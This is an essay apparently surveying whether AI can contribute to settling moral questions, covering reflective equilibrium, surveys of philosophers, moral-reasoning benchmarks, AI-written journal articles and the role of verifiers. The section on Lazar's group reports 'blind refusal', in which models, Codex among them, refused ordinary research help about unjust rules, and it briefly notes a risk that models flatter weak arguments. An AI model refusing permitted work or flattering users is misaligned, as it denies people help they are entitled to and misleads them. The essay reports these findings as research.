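A 2007 Harvard handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?*, distinguishes the method from the much more controversial theory that reaching equilibrium justifies a person's beliefs. Richard Brandt objected that initial confidence in a judgement is no reason to think it true, so people who make all their beliefs fit together may end up with a consistent fiction. Someone convinced that killing at random is a duty could in principle reach equilibrium too. Even reasonable people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, and Rawls accepted that one person might have several possible ones.

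According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon replies that people don't have to regard everyone who has reached equilibrium as justified. They can trace where two people's reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If both choices still look good, more than one view may be justified. This is sensible, but deciding who made the better choice requires another moral judgement, so two people who disagreed about the surgeon may disagree about that too.

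In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith raises the possibility that people would extend their values differently even after careful reflection. For example, people who ask whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable may find that they could extend their existing values in several directions, and that nothing makes one of those directions correct.

Philosophers can often reject a moral position as incoherent, but they can seldom show that a coherent one is correct. Moral judgements limit which theories are acceptable, much as clues limit the solutions to a sudoku. A sudoku with very few clues has many solutions, so a completed grid can obey the rules and still differ from the one the puzzle's author had in mind. Moral judgements rule out even less, because philosophers may also discard them. If ten moral theories contradict one another and all pass every test of coherence,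 at least nine of them are false.

If a question has only a few possible answers, ruling out all but one settles it. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction. But in ethics, ruling out the simplest form of consequentialism still leaves rule consequentialism, many theories about duties and an unknown number of views that nobody has thought of yet.

### What "settled" could mean

Whether ethics settles questions depends partly on what "settled" means. The surgeon question could count as settled because it has a true answer, even if nobody can identify it. It could also count as settled if somebody knows the answer, if competent people agree on it, or if only a few answers are still taken seriously.

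David Chalmers (2014) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that a good argument can give a person knowledge even when their peers reject it. Chalmers would still know that he is conscious however many people denied that consciousness exists. But a community can't be said to know an answer collectively when its experts seriously disagree about it. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either, since people in many ancient societies agreed that slavery was acceptable.

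Agreement is the easiest of these to measure, and it lets people who haven't studied the arguments use an answer. Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged less on true answers to their big questions, including the basic principles of morality, than scientists have on theirs. He compares two lists of problems. Mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set out in 1900, and partly solved seven more. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, from 1912, had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close.

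Chalmers's explanation is that mathematicians and scientists can reach surprising conclusions from premises that almost nobody will deny, such as axioms and repeated observations. Philosophers can rarely do this, because a strong conclusion usually needs at least one premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. The result is "sophisticated disagreement", in which opponents learn which extra commitments they need and abandon the cruder versions of their views. One of his examples is two-level utilitarianism, which says people should live by simple moral rules and calculate outcomes only in special circumstances. Its supporters can condemn the surgeon and keep much of the original theory.

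Philosophers also make little use of one another's conclusions. Lewis Ross (2026) points out in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* that philosophers have copied the sciences by dividing big questions into small ones, but are suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted. Unlike a mathematician citing a theorem, a philosopher who uses someone else's conclusion about the surgeon usually has to defend it again, so the literature grows without producing an answer.

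### How much do moral philosophers agree?

Bourget and Chalmers ran their first survey in 2009. In 2020 they repeated its 30 questions and added 70 new ones. The table shows the ethics answers from comparable departments, with 931 respondents in 2009 and 648 in 2020.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which general theory is right? | Duties come first (deontology) | 26% | 23% |
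| | Outcomes decide (consequentialism) | 24% | 21% |
| | Character comes first (virtue ethics) | 18% | 18% |
| | Another answer or none | 32% | 38% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) | 56% | 60% |
| | No (moral anti-realism) | 28% | 26% |
| What should the bystander do? | Turn the trolley | 68% | 66% |
| | Leave it | 8% | 12% |

None of the three main general theories gained support over the eleven years, and each had the support of less than a third of philosophers. Eleven years is a short time, and nobody ran such a survey in 1909, so Chalmers's claim about the longer history rests on informal evidence. The table also counts only people who chose a single answer. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed a wider group in 2020 and let people endorse several theories, each of the three had between 31% and 37% support.

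Agreement was greater on some practical questions. In the wider 2020 group, 82% thought abortion in the first three months is normally permissible, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. But they were divided on eating animals, with about 48% accepting eating meat, 26% favouring vegetarianism and 18% favouring veganism.

Philosophers may agree on some of these questions because they share a background, regardless of the arguments. Support for abortion correlated strongly with disbelief in God (0.65), and most respondents were atheists. Social change may also explain older agreement. Chalmers suggests that nearly all philosophers accept human equality partly because society came to accept it.

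Some moral questions look settled by any ordinary standard. No respectable philosopher now defends slavery, and a student who asked for more evidence would be missing something. Opponents of slavery argued from widely shared premises, such as that it is wrong to treat others in ways one would refuse to be treated. It is hard to say how much these arguments did to settle the question, and how much was due to revolts, economics, religion and law.

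A famous counterexample evidently doesn't end every argument, even outside ethics. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a justified, true belief isn't always knowledge. If someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, their belief is justified but true only by luck. Chalmers counts Gettier's conclusion among the results on which philosophers have largely converged. But in the 2020 survey, 24% of respondents still chose "justified true belief" as their analysis of knowledge, though some may have meant a refined version.

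### Is agreement the right test?

Many philosophers are comfortable with this situation. In the 2020 survey, 4% thought philosophy had made no progress, 47% thought it had made a little and 42% a lot. Those who saw progress may have had in mind better arguments, new options and a clearer view of the drawbacks of each position. Helton (2022) even argues in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* that widespread agreement might be a sign of something wrong.

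Helton imagines two large, very long-lived communities of philosophers. Members of the first agree on the main questions and argue only about details. For example, nearly all might believe that morality consists of maximising pleasure but dispute which version of this view is best. Members of the second keep disagreeing about everything, and each generation overturns the assumptions of the last. Helton finds it obvious that the first community falls short of the ideal, while the second might be flourishing. If that reaction is misleading, Helton thinks the best explanation is that our methods are too crude for us to imagine how they could lead an ideal community to agree. Either way, disagreement among today's philosophers would not be a sign that they are using good methods badly.

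Readers may dislike a community only because it is so different from their own. Helton replies that unfamiliarity doesn't always cause dislike, since people wanted to fly long before they could. But the reaction to the two communities is a judgement about an imaginary case, and Helton reports that some philosophers don't share it. The reaction is also weaker for ethics, since a community that had agreed for a thousand years that slavery is wrong doesn't seem defective. Helton claims only that some areas of philosophy are better off without agreement, leaves open which ones, and draws most examples from outside ethics.

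People need answers to ethical questions, though they may not need a philosophical account of time. A surgeon has to decide whether to operate, and a hospital has to have a policy. Most hospitals avoid the deeper question of whether consequentialism is true, because consequentialists and their opponents can both support a ban on killing patients for organs.

### If moral truths don't fit together

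Reflective equilibrium assumes that moral truths form a system, so that a conflict between two judgements is a sign of error. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) questions this assumption for ethics and other normative subjects, which concern what people should do or value. Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent and linked, so that one can infer some from others.

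Factual truths are often linked, so that some can be inferred from others. If a record shows that someone was born in 1920 and died at the age of 50, they died in 1970 or 1971, and a record that gives 1985 as the year of death conflicts with the first. A language model can in principle use such links to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. Queloz argues that to the extent that moral truths lack these links, a model can't do this for ethics, and people should rely on it less for practical decisions.

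The surgeon case shows what such a failure might look like. Perhaps the surgeon has a real obligation to help the five and a real obligation not to kill the one, with no common measure for comparing them. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that conflicts of obligation differ from conflicts of belief. Someone who discovers that two factual beliefs conflict has a reason to drop one, but someone who has to break one of two promises may rightly regret it, because the broken promise still counted. If Williams is right, a person who feels the pull of both obligations may have made no mistake, and a philosopher who removes one for the sake of consistency may be rejecting something true. This also limits what researchers can learn from testing whether an AI model's moral answers are consistent.

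*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputes Queloz's diagnosis and blames the design of current AI systems, which it describes as indifferent to systematic structure in any subject. That may be true, but if moral truths were not linked to one another, even a better-designed system would have no links to use.

Philosophers disagree about whether morality rests on general principles. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 55% favoured moral generalism, roughly the view that it does, and 34% favoured particularism, which holds that a reason in one case may not be a reason in another. A particularist can condemn a surgeon who kills one patient to save five with the organs, approve of turning a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and deny that any principle has to connect the two judgments. This makes particularism almost impossible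 to refute with a counterexample, but it also gives particularists little guidance in unfamiliar cases, such as what people now owe to those who will live in 2500.

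## What has AI contributed to ethics and philosophy so far?

Mathematicians can list theorems that AI has proved, but nobody can make a similar list of moral questions it has answered correctly, because there is no established set of correct answers to check against. Researchers have instead measured how well AI models reason about moral cases and how much AI-written text reaches philosophy journals.

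### Grading moral reasoning without an answer key

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how language models reason about 1,000 moral scenarios, drawn from everyday dilemmas, dilemmas about AI, published case studies and ethics debates. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each scenario, with about 23 criteria on average. Most of the criteria concern the reasoning, such as which considerations an answer should mention and how it should weigh them. An AI judge decides whether a model's answer meets each criterion.

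Suppose a town asks a model whether to bury toxic waste in containers that will last about 400 years, which would endanger people living there in 2500. A rubric for this invented case might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Mentions the harm to people after the containers fail | 3 |
| Considers what a safer method would cost people today | 2 |
| Acknowledges disagreement about how much future people's welfare counts | 2 |
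| Gives a clear recommendation | 1 |
| Treats the decision as purely a question of cost | −2 |

An answer that meets every positive criterion except the third earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%, whether it recommends for or against burying the waste. A rubric like this measures whether an answer is reasonably argued, so it can give a high score to one with a mistaken conclusion.

The best models scored about 60% to 70% on MoReBench. Neither a model's size nor its results on other reasoning benchmarks predicted its score well. The models also handled some moral theories better than others and leaned towards utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

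A score of 65% means little without a philosopher's score for comparison. If two equally good philosophers each wrote 23 criteria for the same scenario and had 15 in common, each would meet only 65% of the other's criteria.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) therefore gave models the same task as the philosophers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and four small open models wrote their own rubrics for 100 of the scenarios. MoReBench's AI judge then checked whether each point in the philosophers' rubrics also appeared in a model's rubric. The paper concluded that models match experts at writing rubrics. If so, the middling scores on MoReBench are due more to the test than to the models' ability.

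This comparison relies on the AI judge to decide whether two differently worded criteria make the same point, and a lenient judge would make the models look better. A rubric with 60 criteria is also more likely to contain any given point than one with 20. Because the philosophers' rubrics are the standard, a model would get no credit for including an important consideration that the philosophers had missed.

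### Noticing what matters

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, defines "normative competence" as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Lazar's research group at Johns Hopkins University has mostly studied the first two parts, which Lazar calls analytical competence. Acting on reasons is a separate skill, since a person can know what is right and not do it.

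Lazar does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. Following Rawls, he assumes that people in a liberal democracy will reasonably disagree about deep moral questions, so he thinks a test should not reward a model for matching one set of verdicts. This makes the tests fairer, but even a perfect score would not show that a model had got a moral question right.

In 2025 the group compared six language models with professional philosophers and people without training in philosophy. On standard moral vignettes, the models generally did better than the untrained people. The group then wrote new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. Philosophers usually leave such details out of their examples, so readers don't have to pick out the relevant facts. Thomson's surgeon case, for example,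 doesn't mention the weather, the hospital's budget or the healthy patient's job.

AI has improved quickly since then. Lazar now thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human and appear to have the perceptual abilities that earlier systems lacked. To see this, Lazar suggests asking a leading model about any moral problem and comparing its answer with what most people would say. Many readers who try this will get the same impression, but we would expect sensible and sophisticated answers from a fluent writer who has read most of moral philosophy. The median human is also a low standard for a contribution to ethics, since specialists write most of the literature.

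Lazar's group also studies whether a model's preferences are coherent, which a program can check without an answer key. For example, it can detect the cycle if a model prefers saving a child to saving a doctor, a doctor to a pensioner, and a pensioner to a child. But a model that always preferred to save the richest patient would pass this check, so passing doesn't show that a model's values are good.

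The group also found a more specific fault, which Lazar calls "blind refusal". Models strongly favour making users comply with rules, even absurd, unjust or illegitimate ones. This seems to happen because developers train models to obey the rules that apply to the models themselves, which affects how they treat other people's rules. When Lazar asked for help finding forum posts by people who wanted to get around such rules, OpenAI's Codex simply refused. Claude was reluctant too, but it gave its reasons and helped once Lazar had addressed them.

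A rubric may miss a model's bias toward following rules, since the model could mention every consideration for and against breaking an unjust rule, weigh them in polished prose, and still side with the rule every time.

Models have also become better at judging arguments, according to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company (GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, for example), and larger models did better than smaller ones. They improved even though developers train models to please users, which might lead them to praise weak arguments, and safety training might make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. This fits METR's finding that the best models grade philosophical critiques about as well as a hurried expert. It fits less well with MoReBench, where model size was a poor guide to performance, possibly because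 recognising a bad argument depends more on general ability than writing the analysis that a particular philosopher had in mind does.

### Blind ratings and a writing contest

Rubrics break an answer into parts, but researchers can also ask philosophers to judge a whole answer without telling them who wrote it. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, a news site for professional philosophers, reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) that Yibo Meng and colleagues did this with 16 philosophy scholars over three years. The scholars rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions and gave interviews about AI.

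In the interviews, the participants moved from resisting AI to accepting it as a tool, and then to criticizing it on more principled grounds. They thought that philosophy requires understanding, a body and responsibility for one's claims, all of which AI lacks. Yet in the blind ratings, they credited AI answers with the kind of originality they associated with human philosophers. Weinberg suggests that this may be partly a change of criteria because AI meets the old ones, and partly a real rethinking of what philosophy is.

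A study of 16 people can't show much about philosophers in general, but the participants' two opinions are compatible. An answer can read as original even if its author understood nothing, and a moral argument that people should judge on its merits is no worse because a machine wrote it.

A contest may soon provide better evidence. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore organised the *AI Philosophy Competition* to find out how well AI can write philosophy. Entrants could submit up to three mainly AI-generated essays, each with a report on how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and the moral philosophers Hilary Greaves and Jake Nebel, and the prizes total $11,000. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January.

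Autonomous AI agents could enter, but only with a human "custodian" who gave a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email from an agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and was having trouble with this requirement.

The judges will know that AI wrote most of every essay, so the contest can't show whether they would prefer the winner to a good human essay. The reports on method may be more useful than the ranking. If a philosopher had to choose each of the best essays from a hundred drafts, the AI will have advanced less than the winning essays suggest.

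### How much philosophy involves AI?

Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He explains in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that he ran a detector called MELD on 11,957 published papers from several years. MELD is a language model trained on texts known to come from people or from AI. It gives each text a score, and the user chooses how high a score counts as AI.

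Noichl set this threshold using papers from 2021 and 2022, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. He chose the score that wrongly flagged 1% of these papers. The commercial detector Pangram has a reported false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but using it would have cost about $5 per paper, or roughly $60,000 for the whole sample.

False positives barely affect the estimate. In its developers' own tests, MELD caught 99.7% of AI texts at this threshold. If *p* is the true share of papers with AI text, the detector should flag

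0.997*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

of them. If it flagged 12%, then *p* is about 11%. Missed texts could matter more, because a detector may not recognise the style of the newest models. If MELD caught only 70% of the AI texts in the journals, the true share would be about 16%.

Noichl's 12% estimate counts any text that appeared to have come from an AI model or passed through one, so it includes papers that a philosopher wrote in Italian and translated with ChatGPT. It leaves out papers in which a philosopher took an argument from an AI model and wrote it up in their own words. The estimate therefore measures AI prose and is weak evidence of how many of the ideas came from AI. It also covers philosophy as a whole, and the share in ethics may be higher or lower.

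AI writing seems to be more common in doctoral work in the sciences. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a working paper by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang, who found AI writing in 29% of US science and engineering dissertations from 2026 and in none from before 2023. The subject may explain only part of the gap, since students and established philosophers may differ in how readily they use AI.

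In 2025 Oxford's Practical Ethics blog began *Practically Prompted*, a trial series of posts written openly by language models, with light human commentary. One aim was to find out whether models could go beyond imitating the blog's style and "illuminate the moral tensions in our world". Noichl also found signs that AI-generated papers are clogging philosophy's preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review.

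### An article by Claude in an ethics journal

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the prose, while Claude did the rest. He compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor working with a doctoral student. The journal listed him as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments.

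Goldstein said his goal was "to discover new, important truths", and he thinks philosophers discover more of them when they use AI well. Jason Brennan, the editor-in-chief, called the publication an experiment. Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that the journal hoped readers' arguments would help it decide on a policy, including whether to require more prominent disclosure.

Within weeks, the journal decided to stop accepting AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. Lazar, an associate editor of the journal, announced the decision. The journal explained that academic journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that authors have many other ways to share knowledge, but the profession has few other ways to identify talent.

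This reason does not depend on the article's quality or on ethics in particular. A mathematics journal could give the same reason for refusing an AI-written proof that Lean had checked. The ban is therefore poor evidence that AI does bad moral philosophy. The article is also limited evidence that AI does it well, because a professional philosopher chose the thesis and corrected the mistakes.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gives a reason for rejecting AI-written philosophy that does depend on the missing verifier. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he argues that human authorship is some evidence that a philosophical view is worth considering. An expert who writes a sentence makes many small choices and responds to considerations they may not be able to name. An expert who only approves an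 AI's sentence may accept wording they would never have chosen, so their approval gives readers a different signal. Schwitzgebel does not want philosophers to reject all uses of AI in writing.

Readers can't check a moral argument as Lean checks a proof, so they may reasonably care whether an experienced person thought hard about each step. But authorship is a poor check, because experienced philosophers have thought hard about the surgeon case for decades and reached opposite conclusions.

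On 7 October, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published its own policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026). The editors describe philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding rather than merely producing truths. The Fields medallists said much the same about mathematics. The editors call their policy precautionary because they think being too strict is less risky than being too permissive, and they expect to revise it as AI and opinion change.

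The journal requires authors to declare every use of AI. Editors may reject a paper without review if AI supplied its arguments, proofs, examples or summaries of other people's work, and more AI use makes rejection more likely. But authors may be allowed to use AI to write code for formal models. Code is the only kind of work on the list that a programmer could test by running it, though the policy doesn't give this as the reason for the exception.

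Other institutions have made different choices. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* quotes a rule from the journal *Ethics* that authors who use AI-generated content must disclose which tools they used and how. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer a one-time prize for essays in the philosophy of mind that may include AI assistance, alongside its usual prize. Entrants must remove anything that reveals whether they used AI, so the judges will not have the evidence that Schwitzgebel values.

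### More papers for the same referees

AI makes papers easier to write, but philosophers still have to read them. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that some philosophy journals have received a flood of AI-generated submissions. In *New* (Weinberg, 2026), Lazar, who edits a new series of volumes on the philosophy of AI, observes that AI systems can now produce a "superficially-plausible" philosophy paper from a single request.

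The best measurements come from management research, which also relies on human judgement. A study of 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science* and 10,389 reviews found that submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. If referees write no more reviews than before, a 42% rise in submissions leaves each one with about 30% fewer reviews on average.

A large increase in weak submissions can lower the quality of a journal's articles even if its referees are as careful as before. If 10 of every 100 submissions are good, and referees accept 80% of the good ones and 5% of the rest, the journal publishes 8 good papers and 4.5 weak ones, so 64% of its articles are good. If it then receives 42 more weak submissions, it still publishes 8 good papers but 6.6 weak ones, and the share of good articles falls to 55%. If AI also makes weak papers look better, so that referees accept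 10% of them, the share falls to 38%.

These figures are invented, and two differences limit how far the *Organization Science* result applies to ethics. Management researchers mostly report data, so referees can check the sample and the statistics, while referees in ethics can check only the argument. Reviewing may therefore be harder to speed up in ethics. Submissions could also rise more, because an AI model can write a complete philosophy paper but can't conduct interviews in a company. AI was not necessarily responsible for the whole 42% either, since submissions to a journal can grow for other reasons.

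Some weak papers are quick to reject. Graham Harman, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), writes that the papers he suspects of being AI-written usually have faults that would lead to rejection anyway. In one he had just reviewed, at least half the sentences were little more than comma-separated lists of terms. But referees notice badly written AI papers and may never suspect those that a careful author has revised.

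Computers could take over part of the work, such as confirming that cited sources exist. The Prindle Post (2026) describes a dispute in which Ognjen Arandjelović, writing in the journal *Bioethics*, criticised the references in an article on medical ethics and proposed that editors check references themselves. A program can quickly detect a source that doesn't exist, but working out whether a real source supports the author's claim takes more judgement.

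Weinberg notes that journals have received referee reports written by AI. If one AI model writes a paper and another writes the report, publication no longer shows that a philosopher found the argument convincing. In Ding and colleagues' ranking of checks, the journal has then moved down from expert judgement to something closer to agreement among AI agents. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* forbids referees to use AI to write reports or to share manuscripts with it.

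In April 2027, editors from *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and other journals will meet at New York University to discuss a joint response. Philosophers commenting on Weinberg's post doubted that the profession could agree on one.

### Has AI changed expert opinion on any moral question?

In October 2026, the philosopher and computer scientist David Strohmaier wrote in *AI for Philosophy* that there were no well-documented instances of AI solving a philosophical problem. He expects AI to drive a significant share of philosophical research and welcomes the change, so he has no reason to understate its record.

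Strohmaier thinks current models can already help. Philosophical questions often depend on one another. For example, a question about free will may depend on the meaning of "can" and on physics. People can follow only a few of these connections, but AI agents could turn thousands of published theories into formal statements and search for counterexamples. He expects the best results in areas where verification is possible, such as decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He concedes that models struggle to produce innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points.

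Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying something similar with Pensatura, an AI system for answering philosophical questions on demand. Clay (2026) reports in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* that a working prototype already uses about 2 billion tokens a day. At that rate, it would take 65 days to use as many tokens as OpenAI's agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes proof. Pensatura records each argument's premises, how they are meant to support the conclusion, and objections to the argument. It uses Lean to check the arguments it can formalise. It began with questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give an AI system that helped design its own tests.

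Clay has not yet published an evaluation of its answers. He asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success, a question that OpenAI did not have to ask about the Navier–Stokes equations.

AI could also contribute to ethics as a subject of experiments. Lazar points out that philosophers have long debated whether a moral theory should serve as a standard of right action or as a procedure for making decisions, but have never been able to test what it would be like to follow only one. They could now train one model to calculate the outcomes of every choice and another to follow simple rules. If the second model's choices turned out better, two-level utilitarians would have new evidence that people should follow rules too. But this evidence would concern a factual premise, so someone who thinks that outcomes are not what matters in the surgeon case could accept it without changing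 their view.

None of the studies of AI's skill or output measured whether philosophers have moved closer to agreement on a moral question. Repeating the PhilPapers survey could detect such a change, but only a large one. With samples like those from 2009 and 2020, a difference of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance, and support for the main moral theories changed by less than that between the two surveys. Even a larger shift would not show whether AI had caused it.

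Asking AI models to answer as philosophers would be much cheaper than running a survey. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, compared such simulated answers with philosophers' real survey answers from 2020. The simulated answers showed less disagreement than the real ones, partly because the models gave specialists in the same area very similar views. A researcher who relied on the simulated answers could conclude that a moral question was nearly settled when philosophers still disagreed about it.

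## Is the lack of an automatic verifier the real reason for the gap?

AI has proved famous theorems but has yet to settle a moral question. The lack of an automatic verifier for ethics is only one of several differences that might have produced this gap. Companies also spend far more on mathematics and programming than on ethics. Mathematicians ask more precise questions than moral philosophers do, and they agreed on what counts as an answer long before anyone wrote a proof checker.

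### Five fields and six factors

The table compares five fields on six factors that could speed up or slow down AI progress. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Formal proof | Programming | Laboratory biology | Law and essays | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written training data | Little | Very large amount | Large amount | Very large amount | Large amount |
| Money and AI companies' interest | High | Very high | High | High | Low |
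| Sharp questions | Nearly always | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Physical experiments | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Agreement on what counts as an answer | Almost complete | High | High | Partial | Low |
| Automatic verifier | Exact | Tests, which miss errors | Rare | None for the argument | None for the premises |

The amount of available data does not explain the gap well. People have written about ethics for more than two thousand years, while formal proofs are scarce. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A model could just as easily write a hundred million essays on whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five patients, but without a way to grade them,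 a developer would not know which ones to train on.

Money is a more plausible explanation for the gap. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) extends his earlier account of verifiability. He now thinks that a model's strengths depend both on whether a task is verifiable and on whether "labs care" about it. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy attributes much of this to somebody at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data. A program can check a chess game perfectly, but that alone did not make GPT-3.5 a good player.

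However, AI companies' interest in a field depends partly on whether its results can be checked. Pure mathematics earns these companies little, yet OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, probably partly because a checked proof is hard to dispute. A company that announced a solution to the trolley problem would convince few people that its model was the best.

Precise questions also help, but ethics has some of those. "May the bystander turn the trolley?" is a yes-or-no question about a case with few details, and philosophers still disagree about it after decades.

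Law and essay writing have plenty of data and money and need no experiments. If these conditions were enough for fast progress, AI should have advanced there as clearly as in programming. AI may have improved as much in these fields, but that would be hard to show because readers have to judge the quality of a legal argument or an essay. Part of the apparent gap between fields may therefore exist because progress is harder to measure in some of them.

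Comparing five fields can't separate the effects of six factors, especially when those factors tend to occur together. More examples would not necessarily help. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) considers 17,951 job tasks, excludes those that need physical work, and scores the rest on eight dimensions to estimate which ones AI could learn through reinforcement learning. One dimension is whether the task produces something a grader can inspect, and another is how easily developers can simulate its setting on a computer. The index weights all eight equally by assumption, so it can't show which matters most.

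### Two armchair subjects

The need for experiments helps explain why AI speeds up laboratory biology less than mathematics. Wei attributes faster progress in the digital world to how quickly people can try things there. In pure mathematics, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks all fit inside a computer. OpenAI could put about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and publish hundreds of results, but nobody could run 4,000 drug trials that way.

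Moral philosophers, like mathematicians, don't need a laboratory, so the need for experiments can't explain why AI has helped them less. Cao and Yang distinguish between checks that are slow and checks that don't exist. A drug trial may take years, but researchers know beforehand what would count as success. A reader can respond to a moral argument within an hour, but people don't agree on what would show that it had succeeded.

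In July 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog drew an optimistic conclusion from the same fact in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The post argues that once there are huge numbers of capable AI systems, the need to interact with the physical world will limit research more than thinking will. Because philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning it can be done by reasoning alone, it could progress faster than the sciences that depend on experiments.

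Bentham's Bulldog grants that this argument is about speed and does not show that AI will be good at philosophy. To support that further claim, they compare AI with people, who know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false traces of a longer past. People acquired some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, though evolution did not select for it, and AI developers can aim for philosophical skill directly. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

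Mathematics and ethics are both armchair subjects, but only mathematics has moved very fast with AI, so being an armchair subject isn't enough. If OpenAI had put 4,000 open moral questions to its model, it would have received 4,000 competent essays and had no way to pick out the hundreds that were right. The examples of unverifiable knowledge are also mostly things that nearly everyone already believes, so they are a poor guide to questions on which experts disagree.

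A defender could reply that AI isn't good enough yet. Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below doctoral students, so progress in ethics may still speed up. But models got past the undergraduate level in mathematics partly by practising on problems with checkable answers. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, in which case a model that started from wrong moral intuitions would still be wrong.

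The philosopher Timothy Williamson's account of his subject gives another reason for optimism. The forum post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarises his view that philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Its methods overlap with theirs, and it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. The post concludes that AI able to automate the sciences should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies of a model working on small problems at once.

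The post's writer nonetheless thinks Wei Dai's opposing view is more likely to be right. Dai observes that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would suit both. A commenter adds that logic and set theory give an imperfect formal account of mathematics, and that philosophy has nothing remotely similar.

Williamson could be right about method even if philosophy continues to progress slowly. Economists and physicists both build mathematical models, but physicists can more often test theirs. Biology and mathematics are both sciences, yet AI has sped them up at different rates, so we can't infer how much AI will speed up ethics from the claim that ethics is a science. Many copies of an AI can also divide the work only if each can rely on the others' results, as mathematicians do and philosophers seldom do.

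### Contrasts within a field

Comparing two kinds of work in the same field is fairer than comparing whole fields, because the same companies train the same models for both kinds of work, with roughly similar data and money. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes one such difference, where a computer can run a candidate program, check a formal theorem or repeat a calculation, but experts have to judge whether a result is new, what it explains, and where a physical approximation stops being valid.

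In formal mathematics, AI is better at proving theorems than at choosing definitions. *Formalization of QFT* (2026), an account of translating quantum field theory into Lean, found AI most effective at filling in individual steps of a proof, while human help remained valuable for formulating definitions. Models sometimes followed analogies that were nearly right, and the resulting code still compiled. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) identifies definitions as a key failure point of the best systems for translating whole theories. A bad definition can go unnoticed through several layers of work, and correcting it means revising everything that depends on it.

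In Lean, programmers write `sorry` where a proof is still missing. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) studies the work that remains once every `sorry` is gone. A finished proof can still burden later users with duplicated definitions or awkward conversions between kinds of object. The study therefore examines experts' complaints about a partly automated project to determine which ones an automatic loop can fix and which need judgement about future use.

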